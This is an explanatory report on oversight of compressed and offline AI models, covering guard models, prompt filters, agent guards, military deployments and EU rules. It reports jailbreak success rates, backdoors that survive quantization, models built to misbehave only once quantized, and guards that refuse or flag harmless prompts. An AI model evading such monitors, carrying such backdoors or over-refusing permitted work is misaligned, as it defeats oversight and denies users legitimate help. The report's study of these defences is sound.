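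Fedorov and colleagues started from the 1-billion-weight version of Llama 3.2 and shrank it in four steps:

| Step | Size afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.8 GB |
| Remove 4 of the 16 layers and about a fifth of each remaining feed-forward layer | 2.1 GB |
| Round most weights to 4 bits | 0.9 GB |
| Round the table that turns words into numbers to 4 bits | 0.5 GB |
| Keep only 20 of the 128,000 possible output tokens | 0.4 GB |

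They simulated most of the rounding during training and used the 8-billion-weight Llama Guard 3 as a teacher. The finished file is 440 MB. *Less Is More* (2026), an account of putting language models into a mobile game, lists Gemma 3 1B at 1,005 MB and the smallest Gemma 4 model at 2,583 MB. Adding the guard would increase storage by 44% for Gemma 3 1B and 17% for the Gemma 4 model.

The next table compares the compressed guard with the ordinary 1-billion-weight version on Meta's own test data. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of harmful items a guard catches with the share of its warnings that are correct.

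| Language | F1, ordinary | F1, compressed | Harmless items flagged, ordinary | Harmless items flagged, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.899 | 0.904 | 9.0% | 8.4% |
| Portuguese | 0.798 | 0.844 | 10.8% | 11.2% |
| German | 0.851 | 0.847 | 6.0% | 13.5% |
| French | 0.939 | 0.873 | 1.2% | 7.2% |
| Indonesian | 0.875 | 0.833 | 8.3% | 12.1% |

The compressed guard did slightly better in English, but it flagged harmless items more often in six of the eight other languages. Part of the difference may come from training with a teacher model, which Fedorov and colleagues report gave a gain of 1.3 points. The scores may also overstate how well both guards work, since the ordinary version did much worse on the replies that Abbas and colleagues labelled by hand.

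Meta's later Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion weights, which would take up about 6 GB even at 4 bits per weight. Most of the newer small guards come from other developers, and many read the input once and output a score for each label instead of generating text. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) describes a family of such models that scored 80.2 out of 100 on one set of prompts. Llama Guard 3 scored 77.2, Llama Guard 4 scored 71.5, and the 7-billion-weight WildGuard scored 81.5. One model in the family took 0.019 seconds per request, compared with 0.744 for WildGuard. The larger guards still did better at judging replies and at languages other than English.

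Guards that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict are slower still. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) removed only the reasoning from a guard's training and found that the guard was no less accurate. Na adds that the usual tests may be too easy to show a benefit from reasoning.

### Filters that read only the prompt

A filter can be much smaller if it checks only the prompt. *LiteLMGuard* (Nakka, Dani and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that decides whether the main model should answer a prompt. It has 15 million weights, which would need about 30 MB at 16 bits, and took about 135 milliseconds on average on three phones. It was tested in front of seven quantized models with 170 harmful instructions, given directly and in two kinds of jailbreak. On average, it prevented at least 87% of the unsafe replies. At that rate, a model that answered 80% of harmful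 prompts would answer about 10% with the filter.

Nakka and colleagues also report that the filter sorted 94% of prompts correctly, but these prompts were all harmful, so a filter that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The evidence about harmless prompts comes from their own test set, on which the filter was 97.75% accurate. Three of the seven quantized models answered more than 80% of direct harmful requests, but the researchers didn't test the unquantized versions, so this doesn't show that quantization removed any refusals.

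A prompt filter also can't catch a harmful reply to a prompt that looked harmless. And it learns nothing new after training ends, a limitation that Nakka and colleagues acknowledge.

*MOMAT* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that can be updated by adding examples to a database, which is easier than retraining a classifier. An encoder with 0.3 billion weights turns each prompt into a list of 1,024 numbers. The filter looks up the most similar entries in several collections of harmful and harmless examples, and a small network uses the similarities to decide whether the prompt is harmful. If it is, the filter finds a suitable safe reply.

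They tested the filter on two models with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations:

| Model and prompts | Attacks that succeeded, no filter | With filter | Harmless prompts refused, with or without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, AdvBench | 32.5% | 0% | 13.3% |
| Llama-2-7B, second set | 28.0% | 0% | 14.0% |
| Mistral-7B, AdvBench | 68.2% | 0% | 12.7% |
| Mistral-7B, second set | 67.5% | 0% | 17.0% |

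These results may overstate how well the filter works. The test was demanding because the harmless prompts covered the same topics as the harmful ones. But a language model generated both those harmless prompts and the pairs of harmful and harmless examples in the database, so the filter may do worse on prompts that people write. Three other defences also stopped every attack on Llama-2-7B, so the test can't show which of the four is best.

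Most of the attacks the filter stopped had little to do with quantization, although Li, Shen and colleagues present the filter as a remedy for the damage quantization causes. Before quantization, attacks on Llama-2-7B succeeded 28.1% of the time on AdvBench. Quantization raised that rate by 4.4 percentage points, and in the 13-billion-weight version it lowered the success rate by 0.7 points.

On a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, the search took about 150 milliseconds per prompt, not counting the time to encode the prompt. Li, Shen and colleagues also report a speed-up of 4.7 million times, but that figure comes from a simulation of a chip that does the comparisons inside its memory. Storage is a bigger obstacle on today's phones. The 162,084 examples in the speed test, each stored as 1,024 4-byte numbers, take up 664 MB. The encoder needs another 600 MB at 16-bit precision.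 Together they would take up about a third as much space as the 3.76 GB model they protect.

### Guards for assistants that act

An assistant that operates a phone can do harm through actions that look ordinary, such as pressing "Send". Whether an action is safe depends on what the user authorised, perhaps many steps earlier. Zhang, Li and Chen (2026), in *MobileGrail*, trained guard models with 1.6 billion and 2 billion weights to judge this. At each step, the guard reads the user's request, the current screen, the proposed action, up to three earlier steps and its own notes on what the user has authorised. It then either allows the action or blocks it and tells the assistant why.

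The notes make the guard much more accurate. Zhang, Li and Chen tested it on 35 pairs of identical actions, with only one action in each pair authorised. With its notes, the guard blocked only the unauthorised action in 22 pairs. Without the record of what the user had authorised, it did so in 7.

The larger guard also reduced successful attacks on a Qwen3.8-27B assistant from 13 to 3 in 110 tasks. Completed tasks rose from 48 to 58 because the assistant could return to the user's task after a block. Partly successful attacks rose from 12 to 18, mostly because an interrupted attack counts as a partial success in this test.

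A guard that runs on the device keeps the screens private but is less accurate than a cloud model. On a set of 210 harmful tasks and 210 harmless counterparts, the larger guard caught 76.2% of violations and interrupted 15.7% of the harmless tasks. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which runs in Google's data centres, caught 95.5% and interrupted 7.6%. On a recent high-end phone chip, a 4-bit version of the guard used 3.67 GiB of memory and took a median of 4.7 seconds per step, compared with 5.1 seconds for the cloud model. The local guard would add about a minute and a half to a 20-step task.

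### Do the guard and the model fail together?

A guard is most useful when it catches the prompts that the main model gets wrong. Let *p* be the share of harmful prompts that the model answers, *q* the share that the guard misses, and *r* the correlation between the two kinds of error. The share that gets past both is

*pq* + *r* × √(*p*(1 − *p*) × *q*(1 − *q*)).

If the model and the guard each fail on 10% of prompts and their errors are unrelated, 1% of prompts get past both. With a correlation of 0.3 between their errors, that rises to 3.7%. With a correlation of 1, it is 10%, so the guard adds nothing.

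No one appears to have measured this correlation for a compressed guard and a compressed model, but there are reasons to expect it to be positive. Llama Guard 3-1B and the Llama-3.2-1B chat model started from the same pre-trained weights, so they may share gaps in what they learned. Language is another likely cause, because both guards and chat models tend to do worse outside English. However, the guard and the model have different weights after training, so their rounding errors also differ, and there is no obvious reason for those errors to affect the same prompts.

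Zhang, Li and Chen did test whether rounding makes a guard worse on its own. They compared two versions of their 2-billion-weight guard, before its final stage of training, at three levels of precision:

| Guard | Violations let through: 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | Harmless tasks interrupted: 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long reasoning | 19.0% | 18.3% | 22.1% | 14.3% | 11.0% | 10.5% |
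| Short reasoning | 17.9% | 18.3% | 19.0% | 18.1% | 14.8% | 14.3% |

The 4-bit guards missed slightly more violations and interrupted fewer harmless tasks, so rounding may have made them slightly more permissive. But the largest increase in missed violations was about nine out of 290, which could be chance. The 16-bit guards also ran in a different program from the others, which could have affected the results. The guard seems to tolerate rounding about as well as most chat models do, although these net rates can hide changes in individual verdicts that cancel out.

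Another design saves memory by reading the main model's activations instead of running a separate guard. *ADTGuard* (2026) adds a detector with 15.6 million weights to Qwen3-8B and reports results competitive with separate guards of 4 to 12 billion weights. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) points out that such a detector works with only one model and can't screen a prompt before that model processes it. This design is also the most exposed to shared failures, because any damage to the activations affects both the model and the detector. Pruning weakened similar detectors in Fu and colleagues' experiments, so a developer who compresses the model should retest the detector, and perhaps retrain it.

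### What Apple and Google put around their models

On Android, apps reach Gemini Nano through a system service called AICore. *An introduction to privacy and safety for Gemini Nano* (Zhang and Couque, 2024) describes three layers of protection: the model's own safety training, safety examples in any further training for a particular app, and filters that check both the prompt and the reply before the app receives a result. AICore handles each request separately and keeps no record of the prompt or the reply.

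According to Google's current documentation, *Gemini Nano*, AICore manages the model's distribution and updates so that app makers don't have to. AICore has no direct internet access and downloads models through a separate open-source component, whose functions must be justified on privacy grounds. This is close to the compromise described in the previous section, in which corrections can reach the phone without conversations leaving it. But because AICore keeps no record of prompts, Google can't learn from it which ones got past the filters.

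Apple's *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (2025), a talk for app developers, describes guardrails that also filter both input and output. They check the app's instructions, the user's prompts and any calls to other software, and they check the output to catch harmful replies to prompts that the input check missed. Apple tells developers that they remain responsible for their own apps and should add safety instructions, limit what users can type where possible, and prepare for risks specific to their app. A recipe app, for example, might need an allergy warning.

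The engineers compare these layers to slices of Swiss cheese, where a problem gets through only if the holes line up. Neither company's documents report how often the layers miss the same problems, how many harmful prompts the filters catch, or how many harmless ones they block.

Complaints from developers suggest that guardrails wrongly block requests often enough to matter. In the forum thread *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data*, a developer reports that the guardrails on iOS 27 rejected a harmless sporting name. In another thread, *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, Apple staff ask developers to send in wrongly blocked prompts to help find cases that Apple's tests miss. This is voluntary reporting in practice, but it depends on app developers noticing the errors and reporting them.

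Apple promises to keep updating the model and the safety system. *Introduction to Foundation Models*, an independent guide, notes that the model has no separate version number because Apple ties it to operating system releases. Updates can change how an app behaves, and Apple's *Foundation Models* documentation advises developers to keep separate prompt versions for different model versions.

### Robots

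Robots are the clearest case for having more than one local safeguard, because a robot can do harm without producing any text. Google's Gemini Robotics On-Device takes in an instruction, camera images and the robot's joint positions, and outputs only numbers that control the robot's movements. The model therefore can't explain a refusal, and there is no reply for a text filter to check.

Google's *Gemini Robotics On-Device Model Card* (2025) recommends adding a separate reasoning model to assess whether a task is safe, and low-level controllers, designed for the particular robot, to prevent collisions and limit force. If someone tells a robot to pour drain cleaner into a drinks bottle, the controllers can make it hold the bottle gently and avoid hitting anyone, but only the reasoning model could detect the danger, because the controllers have no information about what the liquid is.

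Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), the card for the version released in July, repeats this advice and also recommends safety mechanisms in the hardware. These recommendations concern components other than the model, so the company that builds the robot has to put the system together. Google reports testing particular robots for collisions, quality of movement and performance in unfamiliar conditions, but the card gives no safety results. It also excludes mobile robots, because Google tested the model mainly on stationary two-armed robots.

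The reasoning model is the hard part to provide offline. Google emphasised at launch that its first on-device model needs no network, but it handled the safety of instructions and content through its Live API, an online service, according to Parada (2025) in *Gemini Robotics On-Device brings AI to local robotic devices*. The 2026 reasoning model can detect people nearby and stop the robot if someone comes too close. Google offers it through AI Studio and a platform for businesses, which are also online services, according to Parada (2026) in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*. Of the three models in that announcement, Google describes only the one that moves the robot as built to run on it. A robot that lost its connection would therefore keep its force limits but lose this reasoning model, unless the builder had installed a substitute.

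Compression can add errors of its own. *Recti-Q* (2026) finds that quantization can make vision models much worse at handling distorted images, even when their accuracy on clear ones stays high. In one example, a quantized model misreads a distorted road sign as "No Entrance". The paper proposes a small add-on that corrects the quantized model's signals just before the final decision. The rest of the model stays the same, so a developer could send just the add-on to a robot over a slow connection.

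### Substitutes for remote control

Developers can also try to replace some of the remote functions themselves. Some substitutes are already common, while others remain proposals for offline models:

| Local substitute | What it partly replaces | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower tasks | Monitoring for misuse | In use on phones |
| Signed files | Control over which version runs | In use for apps and system updates, less so for models from third parties |
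| Logs that the device uploads later | Live monitoring | Proposal |
| Permissions that expire | Withdrawal of a faulty version | Proposal |

Limiting a model to narrow tasks reduces what can go wrong when no one is monitoring it. Google offers app makers ready-made functions for summarising, proofreading and rewriting text, and Apple suggests letting users choose from a list of built-in prompts. Apple's software can also restrict the model to filling in a fixed form. However, app makers decide how narrow these limits are, since both companies also let apps send the model free-form prompts.

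A signature lets a device check where a file came from. The developer computes a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key, and the device checks the signature with a matching public key. If a single weight has changed, the check fails. A passing check shows that the file is the one the developer signed, but not that the model in it is safe. A signature on the original also doesn't cover a compressed build made by somebody else. *Quantization Blindspots* (2025) tested defences against backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers. After rounding to 8 bits, every defence tested failed, while the backdoors still worked more than 99% of the time. A developer should therefore compress the model first, then test and sign the compressed build.

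Logs could give the developer a delayed view of what happened offline. To make later changes detectable, the device can link each entry to the one before it:

*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁, entry *n*),

where H computes a fingerprint. Changing entry 3 changes its fingerprint and every later one, so the log no longer matches any fingerprint that an auditor already holds. The method can't reveal a conversation that the device never logged, and it conflicts with AICore's policy of keeping no record. A device could log only the guard's verdicts, without the text. The developer would then learn how often the guard intervened but not whether it was right, and would learn nothing about the harmful prompts it missed.

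An expiring permission lets the model run until a set date, and the device has to contact the developer to extend it. If the developer withdraws a faulty version and each permission lasts 30 days, every copy with a working expiry check stops within 30 days, and after 15 on average if the renewal dates are evenly spread. The same rule would also shut down a rural clinic's assistant after a month without a connection, even if the model had no fault. A longer permission would let the clinic stay offline for longer, but would also let a faulty version keep running for longer. A developer could ease this trade-off by letting an expired model continue with a few low-risk tasks, such as summarising the clinic's own notes.

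## How is oversight arranged on air-gapped and military networks?

An air-gapped system can be a data centre or a single computer in a vehicle, and this difference can matter more for oversight than the lack of an internet connection. An isolated data centre has room for a full-size model, classifiers and logs, and staff with security clearances can work inside it. Google and Microsoft sell isolated clouds like this to governments. A drone or field computer can run only a model that fits its memory and battery, usually a compressed one, and there may be nobody nearby to notice a fault.

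A data centre also pools its users' conversations, which makes rare failures easier to find. If 50,000 analysts on a classified network each had six conversations a day with a model, the one-in-100,000 failure from the earlier example would very probably occur within a day. But finding it would require someone with access to all the logs, and on a classified network that person may not work for the developer. The developer can still find faults in the public version of the same model and send in a correction, but this won't reveal faults that appear only in military work, such as misreading surveillance images.

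### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

In February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply models for classified use by the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) rules out three uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. To enforce these limits, OpenAI relies on four arrangements:

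- The models run only in the cloud, never on edge devices.
- OpenAI runs the safety stack and can update its classifiers. It does not supply models without safety training.
- Cleared OpenAI engineers help the government use the models, and cleared safety researchers stay involved.
- The contract restricts what the department may do, and OpenAI can end it if the department breaks the terms.

In theory, this keeps much of the oversight that is lost when a model moves onto a device. But OpenAI doesn't mention logs in its account, so it is unclear who keeps the conversations and whether the cleared researchers can read them.

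OpenAI writes that the arrangement lets it verify independently that nobody crosses its red lines. A classifier could probably recognise many surveillance requests from their wording, but requests that involve weapons are harder to recognise. A request to rank six vehicles by threat reads the same whether an officer will study the ranking or a program will send a drone to the first vehicle on the list. The guard models for phone assistants had a similar problem, and did much better with a record of what the user had authorised. For a military model, the cleared staff would have to know how each unit uses the answers.

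### Can a cloud model direct a weapon?

OpenAI argues that its models can't power fully autonomous weapons under this contract, because such weapons would require edge deployment. It doesn't explain this requirement, but the likely reason is that an enemy can jam a radio link, and a weapon that depends on a distant data centre stops working when the link fails.

The argument holds for a drone that must keep choosing targets after it loses contact, but it is much weaker for other weapons. Suppose a drone flies at 30 metres per second and a cloud model needs two seconds to receive an image and return a decision. The drone covers 60 metres in that time. This delay is too long for the last moments of an attack, but short enough for deciding which of several vehicles to follow. Ordinary guidance software on board can handle the final approach. A cloud model could also choose every target before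 take-off, so that the drone would need no link. The cloud model could also write the drone's software or label the images used to train a small on-board model.

*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should include the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. By that definition, a cloud model that selected targets could be part of an autonomous weapon even if it ran a thousand kilometres from the drone.

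The published contract language bars the department from using the system to "independently direct" autonomous weapons, but only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". OpenAI's own red line has no such condition. If department policy allowed a weapon to operate without human control, the clause would not forbid a cloud model from directing it. A model that proposed targets for an officer to approve would arguably not be directing the weapon independently, even if the officer approved every proposal within seconds.

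OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so a later change can't loosen the limits. In the published wording, only the sentence on testing cites a dated policy, the January 2023 version of the department's directive on autonomous weapons. The sentence on human control refers to policy in general and gives no date. OpenAI published only the parts of the contract it considers relevant, and unpublished clauses may settle whether later policy changes could loosen the limits.

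Cloud-only deployment also doesn't limit OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and run at the edge. OpenAI's account of the agreement doesn't mention these models.

### What Anthropic wanted and what it could see

The Pentagon was already using Anthropic's Claude for classified work when it fell out with the company over a contract. Anthropic wanted the contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Pentagon had adopted a policy that vendors must accept "any lawful use" of their models.

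Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons because of their current reliability and oversight. In the *Anthropic statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions*, its chief executive wrote that such weapons lack the critical judgement of trained troops and need guardrails that "don't exist today". Anthropic had offered to work with the department on research to make them more reliable, but the department had not accepted. Anthropic added that it would prefer to keep serving the military with its two safeguards in place, but would help move the work to another supplier if the department dropped it.

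OpenAI claims that its agreement has more guardrails than Anthropic's did, because other laboratories had relied mainly on usage policies. Anthropic's court filings partly support this. The government feared that the company might disable or alter Claude during a war. AI News' *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026) reports that Ramasamy, an Anthropic executive, replied in a sworn declaration that staff can't log into the Pentagon's systems, can't see what military users type, and can deliver updates only if the government and its cloud provider approve. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports a later filing in which the company added that the Pentagon can test models before deploying them.

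Anthropic made these statements to defend itself against a charge of possible sabotage, so it had good reason to stress how little it could do. But if Anthropic couldn't see prompts, it also couldn't detect breaches of its own terms. Once Claude was on the classified network, Anthropic's only remaining technical protection was the behaviour it had trained into the model. Only the department or its contractors could check the conversations.

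| | OpenAI's agreement | Claude on classified systems | Disconnected field computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change the model or its filters | OpenAI updates the classifiers | Anthropic, if the government and the cloud provider approve | Whoever can bring in a new file |
| Who can read the conversations | OpenAI doesn't specify | Not Anthropic | Whoever holds the device, if it keeps a log |
| What the developer can do about misuse | Block requests or end the contract | End the contract, if it learns of the misuse | Very little |

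The differences between the middle two columns come from contracts and permissions, since both companies' models run in a data centre. An air gap therefore doesn't determine how much a developer can oversee.

### The government's demand for control

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, requires national security agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can block, disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year.

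The rule has a sound reason behind it, because soldiers who rely on a system in battle shouldn't lose it when a supplier changes its mind or a hacker breaks into the supplier's network. But an ordinary safety update can look much like interference, because a new classifier that blocks a dangerous kind of request also prevents some use of the system. If OpenAI needs approval before it installs one, the department can veto a safeguard that OpenAI describes as independent. The memorandum doesn't mention OpenAI's agreement, and how the two fit together may depend on whether the department counts a classifier as part of the system.

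Approval also delays corrections. On a network where each change needs a signature, a same-night fix like the one OpenAI made to GPT-4o would have to wait for that signature.

The memorandum still requires agencies to oversee their systems. It calls for controllable AI, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action. It also orders standard testing methods and exchanges of data and models across separate secure networks, which could help operators of one network learn from faults found on another. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes the approach as using the technology while building the means to trust it, but *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the civil-liberties group EPIC, argues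 that the document only pays lip service to constitutional rights and privacy.

### The court cases

The Pentagon had by then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) reported receiving the letter about the label on 4 March and argued that the label affected only work done directly under the department's contracts. Anthropic challenged it in court, with mixed results. In August, a judge in Northern California called the label "unlawful retaliation" and found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

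A panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the law as covering suppliers that might sabotage a product or extract data from it, and thought its history concerned hostile states, not a contractor openly enforcing its terms. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). As of 20 November, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) expected the full court to agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

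The Pentagon began moving off Anthropic's models without waiting for the outcome. In September, roughly six months after the letter, its chief technology officer said it had moved about 90% of its classified AI work and expected to move the rest by the end of the month. Contracts and security approvals may account for much of the delay. Still, a department that found a serious fault in a model on its classified network might have to keep using that model for some time.

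### Testing before a model goes into the field

The main US rule for testing weapons that use AI is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which allows the department to develop and field autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons under certain conditions. AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, a summary from a database of AI policies, lists two: the department must test and evaluate the weapons, and people must be able to intervene if a weapon starts to behave in unintended ways. According to Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, the 2023 revision left the core of the directive unchanged.

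OpenAI's contract cites the directive for the rule that AI in such systems must be rigorously tested to ensure that it performs "as intended in realistic environments". A realistic test of a model on a drone would have to use the compressed build, with the same program and hardware as in the field.

Such a test might not measure refusal. If the army wants a model that follows every lawful order, a build that refuses more often after rounding would fail. Kaya's 4-bit Llama might have failed for this reason, because it refused more harmless requests. A build that refuses less often after rounding could pass unless the testers included orders it should decline.

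Rigorous testing is also slow. If a system completes *n* independent trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing a rate below one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 clean trials, or 500 hours at ten minutes each. Updating the model's weights can change its behaviour, so strictly the count should restart after each update. A unit in the field may then have to choose between an old build with known faults and a new one with little testing.

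Some of the objections to revising the directive quickly stem from that trade-off. The June memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an update. A week after the memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a rapid revision could put troops, allies and partners at risk. He asked how the department would limit the danger if it shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force. Definitions are also a problem. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* warns that people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and lethal autonomous weapons, and that this confusion could lead to dangerous oversights in the field.

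Some members of Congress want to put limits on military AI into law, where the Pentagon couldn't revise them by itself. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, June 2026). In October, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include strong safeguards in the bill, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

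The Pentagon is preparing for wider use of autonomous weapons. Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in October, and an internal memo set near-term deadlines for it two months later (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Weapons that must work without a radio link will need models on board, which OpenAI's agreement doesn't provide. The June memorandum lets agencies adapt open-source models or build their own. If the Pentagon did either, it would choose the version, test it, keep any logs and decide when to replace it. The original developer of an adapted model might never learn that it was in use.

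Replacing a build in the field may be difficult because devices may be moving, damaged or under fire. An army does, however, have far more staff and money than the rural clinics served by *Aletheia*, which has no mechanism for updates.

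## Who must test and monitor a compressed copy?

A compressed copy can reach its user without anyone checking whether it still behaves like the original. When an army adapts an open model for its own network, it is at least clear who has to test it. In civilian use, a model often passes through several people or companies before it reaches the user, and each can assume that another has tested it. European law regulates AI models in detail, but it requires few of these people or companies to check a compressed copy.

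### From the developer to the user

In a hypothetical example, a developer publishes a chat model with 8 billion 16-bit weights under a free licence. A volunteer converts it to Q4_K_M and uploads the file. A small company puts the file into an app that screens job applications on a laptop. An employer buys the app because the applicants' data never leave the building.

| | What they have probably tested | How they would learn of a failure |
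|---|---|---|
| Developer | The 16-bit original and any builds of its own | From research, or from complaints that someone traces back to the model |
| Volunteer | Whether the file loads and writes sensible text | From comments on the download page |
| App maker | Whether the app ranks some sample applications sensibly | From customers' complaints |
| Employer | Nothing | By noticing odd rankings |

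Suppose the build ranks older applicants slightly lower than the original did. The employer doesn't have the original to compare it with, and the applicants never see the rankings. If the employer noticed and complained, the app maker couldn't easily tell whether the fault came from the original, the rounding or the app's instructions to the model. If the employer, the app maker and the volunteer each passed on one problem in five, the developer would hear about one in 125.

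Real chains can be longer. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, traces 146 models back to one IBM model, Granite 3.1. People made 18 directly from IBM's version, 13 by quantization and 5 by fine-tuning. The other 128 descend from those 18, directly or through later derivatives. But *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that models at least two steps removed from an original accounted for only 7% of downloads.

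Hugging Face didn't fill the gap in testing, at least in the past, because it didn't require anyone to review a model before it became public, according to *Deep Learning Model Reuse in the HuggingFace Community* (2024). Even if the original model passes its tests, a stranger's compressed copy may be unsafe, because someone can build a model that behaves well at full precision and badly once quantized.

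### What people run

Some of the best data on local models come from computers left open to the internet. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting can expose it to the whole internet. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a January 2026 report on a joint survey with the internet-scanning company Censys, counted 175,108 exposed hosts in 130 countries over 293 days. Q4_K_M, a 4-bit quantization format, appeared on 48% of them. Of all the quantization formats the scans recorded, 72% were 4-bit and 19% were 16-bit.

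Far fewer hosts were open at any one time. More than a third appeared in the scans only once, while 13% of the hosts accounted for nearly 76% of the observations. Censys' *Ollama Drama* separately found about 10,600 exposed copies of the program, about 1,500 of which responded to a test prompt.

The survey also leaves out phones and properly secured computers. But Q4_K_M, Ollama's usual default, was the most common format on university, cloud and home networks, so it is probably common on private computers too.

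Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 were the three most common model families by every count SentinelLABS made. Because use is so concentrated, a fault in one popular build could affect many people at once, but testing a few dozen builds would cover a large share of use. The results would apply only to the exact files tested.

Nearly half of the hosts advertised tool calling, which lets a model run code or operate other software, so a model that no longer refuses a harmful request could act on it as well as answer it. The owners of at least 201 hosts used standard instructions that remove the model's safety limits, and compression is hardly the main concern on those hosts.

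### Does quantizing a model make someone its provider?

The EU's AI Act places its duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", which usually means whoever develops a model and supplies it under their own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count everything the developer does after the main training run begins as work on the same model. The developer's existing duties therefore also cover any quantized copy it makes.

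Anyone else who modifies the model becomes a provider only if the change makes a significant difference to its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicator, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that trained the original. For many language models, the guidelines estimate computation as

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*,

where *P* is the number of weights and *D* the number of training tokens. One of their examples has 1.54 billion weights and 18 trillion tokens, which gives about 1.7 × 10²³ operations. To reach a third of that, a modifier would have to train the model on another 6 trillion tokens.

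Quantization uses far less computation than the threshold. Calibration on 128 samples of 2,048 tokens processes about 262,000 tokens. Even if each one counted as a training token, the threshold would be 23 million times larger. Quantization-aware training uses more, but 5,000 steps of a million tokens each would still fall short by a factor of 1,200. A modifier who can't find out or estimate the original's training computation uses a fixed threshold instead. For most general-purpose models, this is a third of 10²³ operations, which is also far more than quantization uses.

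The amount of computation used to modify a model is a reasonable guide to whether it has gained new abilities, but not to whether it has lost its refusals, since rounding can weaken those with very little computation. The threshold is only indicative under the guidelines, so the European Commission could in principle treat the maker of a badly damaged build as its provider. That seems unlikely, because the Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances. However, the guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

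Another reason the volunteer in the example probably falls outside these rules is that they cover models supplied in the course of a commercial activity. Hugging Face isn't the provider either, since under the guidelines that role belongs to the developer who uploads a model, not the site that hosts it.

The Act exempts even the developer from drawing up technical documentation, which would include evaluation results, if it releases the model under a free licence and the model poses no systemic risk. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ training operations, about 60 times the figure for the model with 1.54 billion weights. Some phone-sized models may not count as general-purpose, because the usual threshold for that is 10²³ operations. A model with half a billion weights trained on 18 trillion tokens would need only 5.4 × 10²². Developers also have until August 2027 to comply for models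 released before August 2025, which include all three leading families in the survey.

### What the other duties assume about a connection

Several other EU rules could reach a compressed copy, but they assume different amounts of contact with it:

| Duty | Who has it | Start | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor models with systemic risk | Developer | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | Some methods need logs and others need no contact |
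| Prevent sexual images of real people without consent, and child abuse material | Provider of the AI system | 2 December 2026 | Monitoring only where the provider keeps control |
| Keep logs of high-risk systems | System provider and deployer | December 2027 or August 2028 | The device can store them |
| Monitor high-risk systems and report serious incidents | Mainly the system provider | In practice, the same dates | Someone passes on what happened |
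| Report exploited security flaws | Manufacturer | 11 September 2026 | The manufacturer finds out about them |
| Provide security updates | Manufacturer | 11 December 2027 | The update can reach the device |

Developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models with systemic risk can follow the voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). Its suggestions for monitoring include bug bounties, anonymous reporting channels and searches of public forums, all of which work for offline copies. Signatories also describe the versions they offer and how risks and safeguards differ between them, which should cover an official 4-bit build. But signatories promise outside evaluators access only to the most capable version and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, which may not include a compressed build.

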